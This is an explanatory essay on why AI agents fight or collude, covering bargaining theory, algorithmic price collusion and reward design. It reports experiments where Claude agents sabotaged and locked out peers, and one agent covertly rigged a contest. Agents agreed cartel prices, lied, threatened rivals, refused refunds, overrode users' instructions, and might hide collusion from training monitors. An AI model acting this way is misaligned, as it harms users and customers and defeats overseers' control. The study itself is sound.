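Even agents with perfect information can fight if they cannot rely on each other's promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest case, a binding contract to cooperate would solve the problem.

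A shift in power creates a harder problem. Suppose A and B will divide a prize of 100 this year and another next year. If they fight now, the winner takes both prizes. A has a 60% chance of winning today, but B is growing stronger, so A's chance will fall to 10% by next year.

If A attacks now, it expects 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 and B expects 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 60 each year, since A would get 120 and B 80. But B could expect 80 from a fight next year, so it would have no reason to hand over 60 and keep only 40. That fight would be worth nothing to A, so B could offer A almost nothing. Even if B gave up all of this year's prize, A could count on only 100 in total, less than the 110 it expects from attacking now.

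B may sincerely want to keep its promise, but A cannot hold B to it later. Clifton suggests that the rising side could commit to not becoming much stronger, or to compensating the other side for its weaker position.

The size of the shift matters. If A's chance fell only to 40%, A could count on at least 30 next year, its expected payoff from fighting then. If B offered 85 this year and 30 next year, A would get 115 in total and B 85, so both would do better than by fighting now. Goldstein cites Fearon's later work for the point that rational agents may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift, whereas sudden shifts are more dangerous. He expects sudden shifts in AI because new abilities may appear abruptly as developers train larger models, and because AI systems may speed up the development of their successors.

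Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of power. In the war of 1967, holding the Golan Heights gave either side a military advantage, so any concession there would have made it easier for the other side to demand more. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in bargaining over whether an AI system may improve itself, or whether people may switch it off. A compromise on either question changes how strong each side will be in any later renegotiation.

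### A prize that the agents cannot divide

Some prizes lose their value if the agents split them. Clifton's example is a holy site that two countries both claim. They could draw lots instead of fighting. If A had a 60% chance of winning, the draw would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while fighting would be worth 50 to A and 30 to B.

After the draw, the loser gets nothing by accepting the result, whereas A would expect 50 from a fight and B would expect 30. Whichever agent loses therefore has a reason to break the agreement unless something binds it, so the problem of an indivisible prize becomes a problem of commitment.

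Money can often solve the problem without a lottery. The two booking assistants described earlier could not split the holiday accommodation they both wanted, but one could pay the other to give way. Agents that act for firms will usually have something to pay with. An indivisible prize is more likely to lead to conflict when the agents have nothing else to trade, or when no payment could make up for losing it.

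### Would advanced AI systems solve these problems?

Clifton asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, would avoid the fights that humans fail to avoid. AI systems might be much better than humans at proving what they know and intend. A system could let the other side examine a copy of it. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, each side could send a copy to inspect the other's, and the copies could report only what the two sides needed to reach a deal.

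The possibility of proof can be enough to reveal private information. In the example with the strong and weak B, a strong B that could prove its strength would do at least as well by proving it. A would then conclude that a B that offered no proof was weak, so A would learn B's strength either way. This reasoning fails if the proof also reveals something the other side could exploit, such as a secret weapon. Agents that can make binding agreements can avoid this problem, because each can disclose on condition that the other promises not to misuse what it learns.

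To commit to a treaty, the two sides could jointly build a successor system whose goal is to carry it out. Clifton cites a result that agents can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone, provided they have no relevant private information, can make binding conditional promises and can draw lots. Like the folk theorem for repeated games, this result shows that such outcomes are possible, not that agents will reach them.

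He gives several reasons why the remedies may not arrive in time. An AI system in an early race might need months to design a more transparent successor, and could fall dangerously behind in that time. AI systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect one another or design successors. And some systems may be so complex that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run resource-intensive simulations of them.

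Partial progress could even make things worse. A system that can make more credible promises can also make more credible threats, and may make them more often. Some of those threats would fail, and the system would then have to carry them out.

#### Commitments that clash

Even with better tools for disclosure and commitment, two agents may commit to incompatible demands. In the first example, the agent that commits first has an advantage. If A binds itself to accept nothing below 65 and B knows this, B does better to take 35 than to fight for an expected 30. B has the same incentive to move first and might bind itself to accept nothing below 45. Either demand would be reasonable by itself, because it falls within the range of deals that both agents prefer to fighting. But the two demands add up to 110, and neither agent can back down.

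An agent runs this risk whenever it has to commit before it knows what the other has done. Clifton suggests that the agents agree in advance on a second bargaining process to use if their demands are incompatible. They could still disagree about this fallback, but each further fallback gives them another chance to avoid a fight.

He also describes surrogate goals, which would limit the damage from threats. A designer would make an AI system respond to a threat of some harmless act, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it responds to threats against what its overseer values. An opponent would then gain as much by threatening the harmless act as by threatening real harm. If bargaining broke down and the opponent carried out the harmless threat, nobody would lose anything that mattered.

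The same coordination problem can arise after fighting has begun. Goldstein gives the example of two sides that each choose between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses limited war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to choose it too.

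Human enemies have managed this with the help of focal points, which are boundaries so obvious that each side expects the other to notice them, such as coastlines or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein worries that people and AI systems would share few focal points, since AI systems may have no cities or civilians.

Copies of one model should find focal points more easily. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a shared programming project, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch, a separate working copy of the code. That similarity might help identical agents agree on a limit, but it gives less reason to expect agreement between agents from different developers.

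#### A taste for harm

Everything so far assumes that fighting is costly by the agents' own standards. For a spiteful agent it is less so, because the harm to the other side partly makes up for its own losses. Suppose that each agent values its own result and subtracts *a* times the other's, as in the earlier example of firms that care about their relative profits. With the same prize, chances and costs as at the start, the deals that both prefer to fighting are:

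| Weight on the other's loss (*a*) | A's share in an acceptable deal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 70 |
| 0.5 | about 57 to 63 |
| 1 | exactly 60, and no better than fighting |

Even strong spite leaves some room for a deal until *a* reaches 1, when the game becomes zero-sum. But spite narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. A narrow range is easier to miss, so every other cause of conflict becomes more dangerous. Clifton mentions two other preferences with a similar effect. A risk-seeking agent is more willing to gamble on a fight, and an unforgiving one would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred deal.

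He considers extreme forms of these preferences unlikely, but training could produce milder ones. If developers keep the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by lowering its own score as long as it lowers the others' scores more. Developers can avoid that pressure by selecting agents on their absolute scores.

### Institutions that make peace pay

Clifton concentrates on how to design the agents, while Goldstein focuses on the rules and institutions around them. Goldstein argues that people should build a world in which AI systems have reason to cooperate whatever their goals turn out to be, as well as trying to align those systems.

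The bargaining model shows how an institution could do this. Suppose a court imposes a fine of 15 on whoever attacks first. In the original example, A now expects only 35 from attacking and B only 15, so neither would attack to overturn a deal that gave A between 35 and 85. Without the fine, the range was 50 to 70. In the two-year example, the fine reduces what A expects from an early attack from 110 to 95. That is less than the 100 A would get if B gave up the whole of this year's prize, so the fine makes a peaceful deal possible even though B still cannot bind itself.

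The court needs to know only who attacked, not what the agents want. But it must be able to collect the fine from the winner. The fine must also matter enough to the agents to deter them, and it would not deter an agent that valued its opponent's losses highly enough.

Goldstein's proposals address the causes of war that he identifies. He recommends better measurement of AI capabilities and systems that analyse information much as humans do, so that the two sides agree more closely about their odds of winning. He proposes a cap on increases in capability to prevent sudden shifts in power. He also suggests granting AI systems territory, which would supply focal points, and letting them take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing states or in a state of their own. Granting territory and political rights is risky because it would make AI systems more powerful, and he regards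 growth in their power as a cause of war.

He limits his argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power. If one side has a 99% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and loses only 1 by fighting, it will demand at least 98. A peaceful deal is still possible, but the weaker side gets at most 2.

AI agents today have few such institutions. Anthropic observes that they enter markets without a reputation to lose or a court to appeal to. Its experiment on a shared server, published in August 2026, gives some idea of how agents handle a dispute when nobody has set rules for settling it.

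### Three agents and one backend

In that experiment, three copies of one Claude model each had to migrate the same Python backend, the part of an application that users don't see, to a different programming language. One copy had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. At first, the copies didn't know about one another. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and observed each episode for four hours.

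According to Business Insider, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each Other*, Anthropic tested six models, two each from its Sonnet line (4.6 and 5), its Opus line (4.6 and 4.8) and its Mythos line (Preview and 5). With all six, agents began sabotaging each other after assuming that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and some disguised what they were doing. Each agent had only a finite task to complete, so they did not need to want unlimited resources to start fighting.

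Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to take any further part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- **No settlement:** the dispute was still going when the episode ended.

About 118 of the 120 Mythos 5 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were the most combative. Business Insider reported that about 60% of their episodes ended by force, and they left dozens more unresolved. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly ended within two hours. Anthropic's written account does not give exact shares for the other outcomes.

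In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left apologies in files or in the notes attached to their code, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and it had behaved badly.

Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by agreeing to a tournament, in which they would compare the application's performance in each language and keep the winner. In the case Anthropic describes, the Rust agent looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust, and it warned itself in its private reasoning not to be seen doing this. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up their tasks.

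#### Skill and restraint

The 98% figure describes how episodes ended, and some of those truces followed a successful attack. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then undid the lock-out and made peace. Anthropic concludes that prosocial behaviour is separate from skill at carrying out tasks, since a more capable model does not necessarily coordinate better and can use force more quickly.

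The evidence for this comes mainly from how the episodes unfolded. By final outcomes alone, Mythos 5 was both very capable and by far the most peaceful. But its agents were often able to win by force before they made peace, so they stopped fighting for some reason other than losing the ability to fight.

Anthropic suggests that the models behaved differently partly because only some considered what the others were trying to do and how they would react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do so and kept escalating, citing their instructions as justification. Training may be another reason. A LessWrong user who shared Anthropic's report could not tell whether Mythos 5's behaviour had emerged by itself, but guessed that Anthropic had trained the model to cooperate. If so, the result is better evidence of what training can achieve than of what happens as models become more capable.

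The experiment also provides little evidence of how often such conflicts occur. A blog post, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, points out that the researchers deliberately created the conflict and gave the agents full control of the server, a combination that is rare in normal use. The agents in each episode were copies of the same Claude model. Anthropic says a behaviour it observed in real deployments inspired the test, but does not describe the cases.

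### Which of Fearon's causes were at work?

The indivisible prize fits most clearly of the three causes. The application had one backend, and each agent had to move it to a different language. The agents also had nothing to offer each other in return for giving way, unlike the booking assistants, which had a virtual currency.

In Clifton's terms, a tournament is a substitute for a lottery, and equally matched agents should prefer either to a fight. Suppose that fighting produces a winner 60% of the time and otherwise leaves the backend unusable. Each of three equal agents then has a 20% chance of completing its task, compared with 33% in a fair draw. A performance contest isn't a fair draw if one language is likely to win, which explains why the agents were now disputing the rules instead of the prize, and why the Rust agent cared so much about the choice of measures.

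The agents also did not know what the others had been told to do, and they mistook conflicting instructions for hostility. This was hardly the problem Fearon describes, in which states conceal their strength because they gain by bluffing. No agent here gained by concealing its instructions, and in many episodes the fighting stopped once the agents had explained themselves. A shared message board and a rule that agents announce their tasks before starting might have prevented much of the trouble.

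The agents also had no way to commit to an agreement. Each had enough control of the server to lock the others out, so waiting was risky and moving first could win everything. In its reasoning, a Mythos Preview agent recognised that cutting off the others' access would be very aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless struggle that would leave the system unusable.

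After a tournament, nothing obliged the losers to accept the result. An agent that cared only about its own migration would have gone back to sabotage if it thought it had any chance of success. The Go and TypeScript agents conceded instead, so they were probably not maximising the objective in their instructions. They may have valued honesty or fair procedure, or cared more about keeping the backend working than about finishing the task. Whatever the reason, some disposition in the models led them to accept a result that purely self-interested agents would have needed a binding contract to uphold. Agents from another developer might lack that disposition.

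### Did the truces serve the users?

After a tournament, only one of the three users has what they asked for. The blog post argues that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded, because the agents replaced their users' instructions with their own agreement without consulting them. Better communication between agents makes such failures more likely if the agents' shared aims differ from those of the people they serve. In another of Anthropic's tests, for example, agents selling the same product used a private channel to agree on minimum prices.

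Part of this complaint can be answered. The three instructions were incompatible, so at least two users would be disappointed whatever the agents did, and a fight could have left all three with a broken backend. Anthropic also notes that instructions carry unstated conditions. For example, a request to buy shoes implies the right size and a sensible price. Few people who ask for a migration to Go would want their agent to sabotage a colleague's work, so an agent that stops fighting may serve its user better than one that follows the instruction literally.

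The way the agents chose the winner is harder to defend. If all three users worked for one company and cared most about speed, they might have chosen a performance test themselves. But a team might prefer Go because its engineers already know it, or TypeScript because the rest of its software uses it. The agents had no authority to decide that performance mattered more, and one of them was pushing for measures that favoured its own side.

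*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends controls that agents cannot negotiate away. Agents would have only the access to a shared system that their tasks require. The system would stop them when instructions conflict or when they keep overwriting each other's work, and would refer the matter to a person. Someone other than the agents would judge whether each task was complete. The paper adds that telling one agent it is in charge does not provide such control. In a separate Anthropic test, where groups of agents built a computer game, appointing one agent chief executive made little difference to the results.

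When agents called a truce by standing down and asking for a human, they came close to this arrangement without any outside control. This delayed all three migrations, but it let the users decide whose task to drop.

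## Collusion: peace among agents at the expense of others

Agents can settle a dispute peacefully and still harm people outside it. If two shops' pricing agents stop undercutting each other, their conflict ends but customers pay more, and the agents' private objectives don't include that loss.

Pricing is the best-studied case because software already sets many prices. Older programs followed rules that people wrote, but newer ones can develop their own strategies through reinforcement learning and might learn to keep prices high even if no one instructs them to.

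### Learning to overcharge

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market. Two firms sell slightly different products that each cost 1 to make, and both set a new price every period. If both charge about 1.47, neither gains by changing its price, so this is the competitive level. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. The demand formula gives these profits per period:

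| | Charge 1.93 | Charge 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.93** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

For the firms, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price counts as cooperating. The table doesn't show the effect on customers. At the monopoly price, they pay 31% more than at the competitive price, and the share who buy from either firm falls from 94% to 73%.

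Each firm set its price by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price. In this market, the situation is the pair of prices that the firms charged last period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Each entry *Q*(*s*, *p*) estimates the discounted profit from charging price *p* in situation *s*, and the algorithm updates one entry per period:

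new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α × (profit + γ × highest entry in the next row)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one period's experience moves the estimate, and γ is the discount factor. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then chose the price with the highest entry more and more often. They couldn't communicate, knew nothing about the market in advance and weren't told to collude.

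Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and normally stopped a session once neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In their main experiment Δ averaged 85%, so each firm earned about 0.32 per period instead of 0.22. Δ stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of random exploration. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, and to less than 60% when one firm entered and left the market at random.

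To find out why the firms didn't undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in response, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The firm that cut first lost money overall in more than 95% of cases.

High prices also depended on the algorithms giving enough weight to future profits. With a discount factor of 0.35, Δ was only 16%. Algorithms with no memory of past prices also gained little. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the high prices depended on punishment, which works here for the same reason retaliation sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

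This kind of collusion is hard to address by law because competition authorities typically pursue explicit agreements, and these firms have made none. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) describes this as a problem of authorship. Although each firm authorises its own agent's prices, nobody authorises the price level that results when the agents respond to each other.

### A proof for the simplest case

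Calvano and colleagues relied on simulations because two learners that keep adapting to each other are very hard to analyse. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) later studied a simpler case, in which two Q-learners share one table and remember only the previous round. They proved that if the table's starting entries are optimistic enough, learners that begin by always defecting end up with win-stay, lose-shift, under which both keep cooperating.

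In the proof, the learners go through three stages. Suppose each learner gets 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0, and the discount factor is 0.6.

1. Permanent mutual defection is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Suppose the table starts by valuing cooperation after mutual defection at 3, and defection at somewhat more. As the learners keep defecting, their estimate for defection sinks towards 2.5. Once it drops below 3, both switch to cooperating.
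2. After a round of mutual cooperation the table still favours defecting, so the learners now alternate between the two. Counted from a round of defection, alternating is worth (1 + 0.6 × 3)/(1 − 0.6²), or about 4.4. If the table values continued cooperation at 6, the estimate for defecting eventually falls below that as well.
3. The learners then cooperate in every round. This is worth 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5, so experience confirms their choice.

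In this version the learners never explore at random. They share a table, so they always make the same move, and neither learns the payoff from defecting alone. Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to learners that occasionally explore, and found similar behaviour in simulations with neural networks in place of the table.

The proof shows that, under narrow conditions, learning can lead agents from defection to cooperation even if no one designed them to collude. It requires the agents to share a table, which competing firms would not normally do. The result also does not apply to the payoffs in the earlier examples, where win-stay, lose-shift can't deter defection.

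### Punishment or poor exploration?

High prices alone do not prove collusion. Baronchelli recounts that in 2011 two Amazon booksellers' pricing algorithms kept responding to each other's prices until an out-of-print biology textbook was on sale for more than $23 million. Neither seller could gain from this, because nobody would pay that price.

Economists distinguish genuine collusion, in which firms keep prices high by rewarding and punishing each other, from spurious collusion, in which algorithms fail to learn that undercutting would be more profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, accept that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible. Economists disagree about which kind Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment produced.

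Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated that experiment with 1,024 pairs of algorithms. Prices again rose about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and a one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs. They then stopped the learning and tested the finished strategies in other ways:

- When they forced one firm to raise its price, the rival cut its own in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, just as it did after a price cut.
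- Against a scripted Grim Trigger player that started by cooperating, 77% of the algorithms undercut it within four periods and never regained its cooperation.
- When they paired algorithms from separate training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level.
- An algorithm that planned the best possible series of prices against its partner's fixed strategy would have earned 17.5% more on average.

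A firm loses if it cuts its price once and then returns to its old strategy, but it can gain from a longer plan that allows for the rival's reaction. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because neither algorithm ever tried such a plan, not because the plan would have failed.

Calvano and colleagues had offered some evidence of punishment. After a small forced cut, both firms dropped their prices further before raising them again. This fits punishment better than a simple drift back to the earlier prices. The reaction to a price rise does not rule out punishment either, because a punishment scheme may respond to any departure from the agreed price. The 17.5% gain is harder to reconcile with punishment, although it shrank to 10.4% in five pairs that trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment.

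In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) explain mathematically how spurious collusion can arise. They consider firms whose tables start with zero in every entry. If all the firms happen to charge a high price while they are still experimenting, they earn a profit, and the entry for that price rises above zero while the entries for untried prices stay at zero. When the experimenting stops, each firm picks the price with the highest entry and keeps it for good, without having learned that undercutting the others would earn more.

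Chica and colleagues prove that this happens with at least a certain positive probability. The same process can lock in the competitive price if the firms happen to try it first. Chica and colleagues also describe tables that produce Grim Trigger, which is a true equilibrium among patient firms, so Q-learning can produce both kinds of collusion.

Other researchers blame poor exploration too. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found seemingly collusive behaviour among algorithms that operate batteries, and argue that it could come from imperfect exploration rather than excessive sophistication. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. It also states that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in real pricing.

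If the critics are right, better algorithms should break up some of these arrangements. *Collusion by mistake*, by Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, reports simulations in which some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the seemingly collusive ones. Peace is unlikely to last among capable maximisers if it depends on neither side noticing an opportunity to exploit the other. But patient, capable agents could also learn punishments that actually deter undercutting, and customers would then be less likely to see prices fall.

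Evidence from real markets does not show which mechanism is responsible. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing tools spread after 2017. The tools raised profit margins only when several competitors used them. This is consistent with either kind of collusion, both of which make drivers pay more.

The difference matters more for remedies. If the high prices depend on two particular algorithms having trained together, a new competitor or a change of software would lower prices, at least for a time. When Calvano and colleagues paired algorithms from different sessions and let them keep learning, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

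### Language models as sellers

Q-learners in the main experiment typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which is too long for most firms in a live market. Language models can start setting prices without that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into much the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. It could communicate with its rival only through prices, and nobody told it that the rival was a computer.

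Both versions of the agents' instructions made long-run profit the top priority. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each version, prices typically ended above the competitive level. The first version led to substantially higher prices, and total profits were close to a monopolist's. A firm could therefore cause collusion with an instruction that looks harmless to its managers and to a regulator.

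Fish and colleagues then examined why the agents kept prices up. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because so few sentences mentioned price wars, the researchers also tested whether planning to avoid one caused higher prices. They reset runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. It set substantially higher prices than it had with its original plan.

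On average, the agents also answered a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. This pattern is consistent with punishment but, as the dispute over Q-learning shows, doesn't prove that undercutting would have been unprofitable. The Q-learners' high prices may have depended on habits that only one pair shared, but that explanation is less plausible for the GPT-4 agents, which had not trained against each other in this market. Their earlier training seems to have made them generally wary of price wars.

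GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning. This suggests that more careful reasoning will not restore competition. An agent told to maximise long-run profit has a good reason to avoid a price war, and a better reasoner is more likely to recognise it.

#### Three to eight sellers

An early survey that Calvano and colleagues cite found that, in experiments, groups of three human sellers rarely colluded without an agreement, and groups of four or more almost never did. Later experiments gave more mixed results. In 2026, Anthropic tested larger groups, with three to eight agents selling goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit.

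When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round. One pointed out that they all paid a wholesale price of 10 and that a price war would only destroy everyone's margin, and it offered to coordinate which niches each of them covered. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. In a separate condition, Anthropic removed all direct communication, but the agents could still see a public board of listings, and they matched each other's prices to the penny.

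The private messages are clear evidence of collusion, because the agents stated what they were doing and why. The matching prices alone are weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under fierce competition, at or just above the wholesale price. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but does not give the prices or profits, so the harm to customers is hard to judge.

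Even so, the result suggests that blocking communication may not be enough to prevent collusion. Sellers can often follow each other just by watching public prices, which customers also need to see.

### Cartels and threats in the same market

Agents that collude with their rivals may also fight them. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses, Anthropic's Claude models often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which Anderson wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports this behaviour and Anthropic's explanation of it.

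A cartel, a threat and a refused refund can all serve the same private objective. A cartel raises profit if a rival agrees to keep prices high. A threat may change the mind of a rival that refuses, or drive it away. Refusing a refund takes money from a customer. An agent that cares only about profit has no reason to treat these as different kinds of act, except that some carry a greater risk of punishment.

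According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed the behaviour to two kinds of training, one specific to running a business and one that taught the model to resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. That is better evidence than an explanation after the fact, because it compares a model that had the training with one that did not. Anderson's account doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds, so either might have been enough alone, or both might have been necessary.

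The explanation also limits what the test shows about profit-seeking agents in general. The instruction to make money did not produce cartels by itself, since a model without the training did not form them. The training that removed restraint in Vending-Bench Arena had a sensible purpose, because a business agent that any swindler can exploit is of little use.

### Helping others at a cost

All the collusion described so far could benefit the agents that took part. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents with separate tasks helped one another, and some sacrificed their own runs to do so.

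A private objective explains this poorly. A stuck agent has a selfish reason to seek help, and another might help if it expected a favour in return. But an agent that gives up its own run loses the reward it was supposed to maximise, and has little time left to collect a favour. Conformity among copies of one model might explain why many agents did the same thing, but not how doing so benefited the agents that lost reward.

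Anderson reports that OpenAI sees subagent training as an important cause. Agents practise working under an orchestrator, an agent that divides a large job and hands out the parts. A subagent does well by accepting work from another agent and following the group's plan. If it learns to defer to other agents in general, it may keep deferring to them when it has a separate task and nobody has put them in charge.

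On this account, reward still shaped the behaviour, but the agents were not calculating how to earn the most reward at the time. Like the CoinRun agent that ran to the right when the coin was elsewhere, they kept a habit from training in a situation where it no longer earned reward. Such agents could collude where a purely selfish agent would refuse. Rewarding each agent only for its own results would not reliably prevent this collusion.

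OpenAI's explanation remains a hypothesis. Anderson notes that many details are unclear, including how much alignment training the models had received. He also wants to know whether other companies' agents behave similarly after similar training. If they do, a specific training method is the likely cause. He considers that less worrying than a general strategy that agents discover because it helps them succeed.

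### Training against one failure can worsen another

Developers want agents that can coordinate on large tasks, avoid needless fights and refuse to collude. Anderson argues that training for one of these aims can undermine the others.

| Training | What developers may gain | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work as a team or under an orchestrator | Less miscoordination | Agents defer to a group too readily and join in collusion |
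| Agents in a team earn reward for their own contribution | A reason for each agent to do useful work | Agents claim false credit, or hide their work so that others can't take credit for it |
| Agents compete, or practise against hostile agents | Resistance to exploitation | Agents threaten and exploit others, and conflict becomes more likely |

The first row describes the suspected cause of the OpenAI agents' behaviour, and the third resembles what happened in Vending-Bench Arena. Competitive training may also make agents harder for people to correct, because an agent that has learned to ignore pressure from other agents may hold on to its current goal more firmly.

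Agents that learn to reciprocate can escape a wasteful fight over a shared server, but sellers can use the same skill to escape a price war and keep prices high at their customers' expense. An agent trained to distrust every offer from a rival would be poor at colluding, but it would also turn down reasonable truces.

A developer might try to keep the benefits of each method by adding a second language model that penalises collusion or threats during training. Anderson doubts that this would be enough. As long as colluding or making threats earns more reward, training also favours agents that do so where the second model doesn't detect it, and several agents might learn to hide it together.

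## Rewards that count other agents

A developer who wants agents to get along can keep the same learning algorithm and change the reward it maximises, so that an agent gets more reward when it helps others and less when it harms them.

Anyone who runs a fleet of robots already has to decide what to reward each robot for. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003), written at NASA, treats this as a design problem. A "world utility" measures how well the whole system does, while each agent pursues its own "private utility". The designer has to choose private utilities that lead to a high world utility when all the agents pursue them. One option is to give every agent the world utility itself. But as with any shared reward, it is then hard to tell which agent earned it, and this gets harder as the fleet grows.

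### Rewarding each agent for what it adds

A difference reward avoids most of this difficulty. It pays agent *i* the group's total minus what the total would have been without that agent:

*Dᵢ* = *G*(all agents) − *G*(all agents except *i*)

The second term does not depend on what agent *i* does, so if the other agents' actions stay fixed, anything that raises *Dᵢ* raises the group's total by the same amount.

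When *x* agents use the pasture described earlier, each one's difference reward is the amount it adds to the group's total, 11 − 2*x*. This is 1 with five users and −1 with six, so a sixth agent stays out, and the total is 25 instead of the 9 that private rewards produce. The agents still maximise their rewards, but each one's reward is now reduced by the loss it causes the others, much as if it were charged a toll.

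In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert tested difference rewards on a grid scattered with tokens of different values. An agent collected a token by entering its square, and each token could be collected only once per episode. With ten agents on 100 squares, those that learned from the value of their own tokens did worse than agents that moved at random, because they all went after the most valuable tokens. Agents that each received the group's total improved slowly, while agents with difference rewards performed almost optimally. With 100 agents on 1,024 squares, the group's total was an even less useful signal, and difference rewards kept their advantage.

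A small example in the same paper shows why. Two agents have two moves each, and there are two tokens, worth 10 and 5. Agent 2 can reach either token, but agent 1 can reach only the one worth 10. If agent 2 takes the larger token, it earns a private reward of 10 and the group gets 10. Its difference reward is 0, because agent 1 would have collected that token anyway. If it takes the smaller token, its difference reward is 5 and the group gets 15.

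Difference rewards do not guarantee the best outcome. Wolpert notes that at an equilibrium no single agent can raise the total, but several agents might raise it by changing together. Suppose two robots can either collect a pebble each, worth 1 apiece, or lift a rock together, worth 10. If both are collecting pebbles, a robot that goes to the rock alone lowers the total from 2 to 1, so both may keep collecting pebbles.

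Agents can also improve the outcome by giving others' earnings only partial weight. Suppose each agent on the pasture adds *b* times the others' earnings to its own. The *x*-th agent then enters if 10 − *x* is more than *b*(*x* − 1).

| Weight on others (*b*) | Users | Total earned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 21 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 24 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 |

Giving other agents' rewards a weight of only 0.2 recovers 7 of the 16 units wasted when agents count only their own. The first small increase in weight recovers the most, because the last agents to enter gain very little themselves and greatly reduce the others' rewards.

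### Guilt and envy

Instead of rewarding agents for the group's total, a designer can make them dislike unequal results. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics. In a group of *N* agents with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_N, agent *i* maximises

*Uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*, 0)

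Both sums run over the other agents. The α term lowers an agent's reward when others are ahead of it, and the β term lowers it when the agent is ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt, and they got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those values, if one of five agents has a reward of 10 and the rest have 2 each, guilt reduces the leader's reward only to 9.6, while envy reduces each of the others' to −8.

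In a game that unfolds over time, agents collect rewards at different moments, so the formula compares running averages that give recent rewards more weight. Hughes and colleagues tried it in two games for five players:

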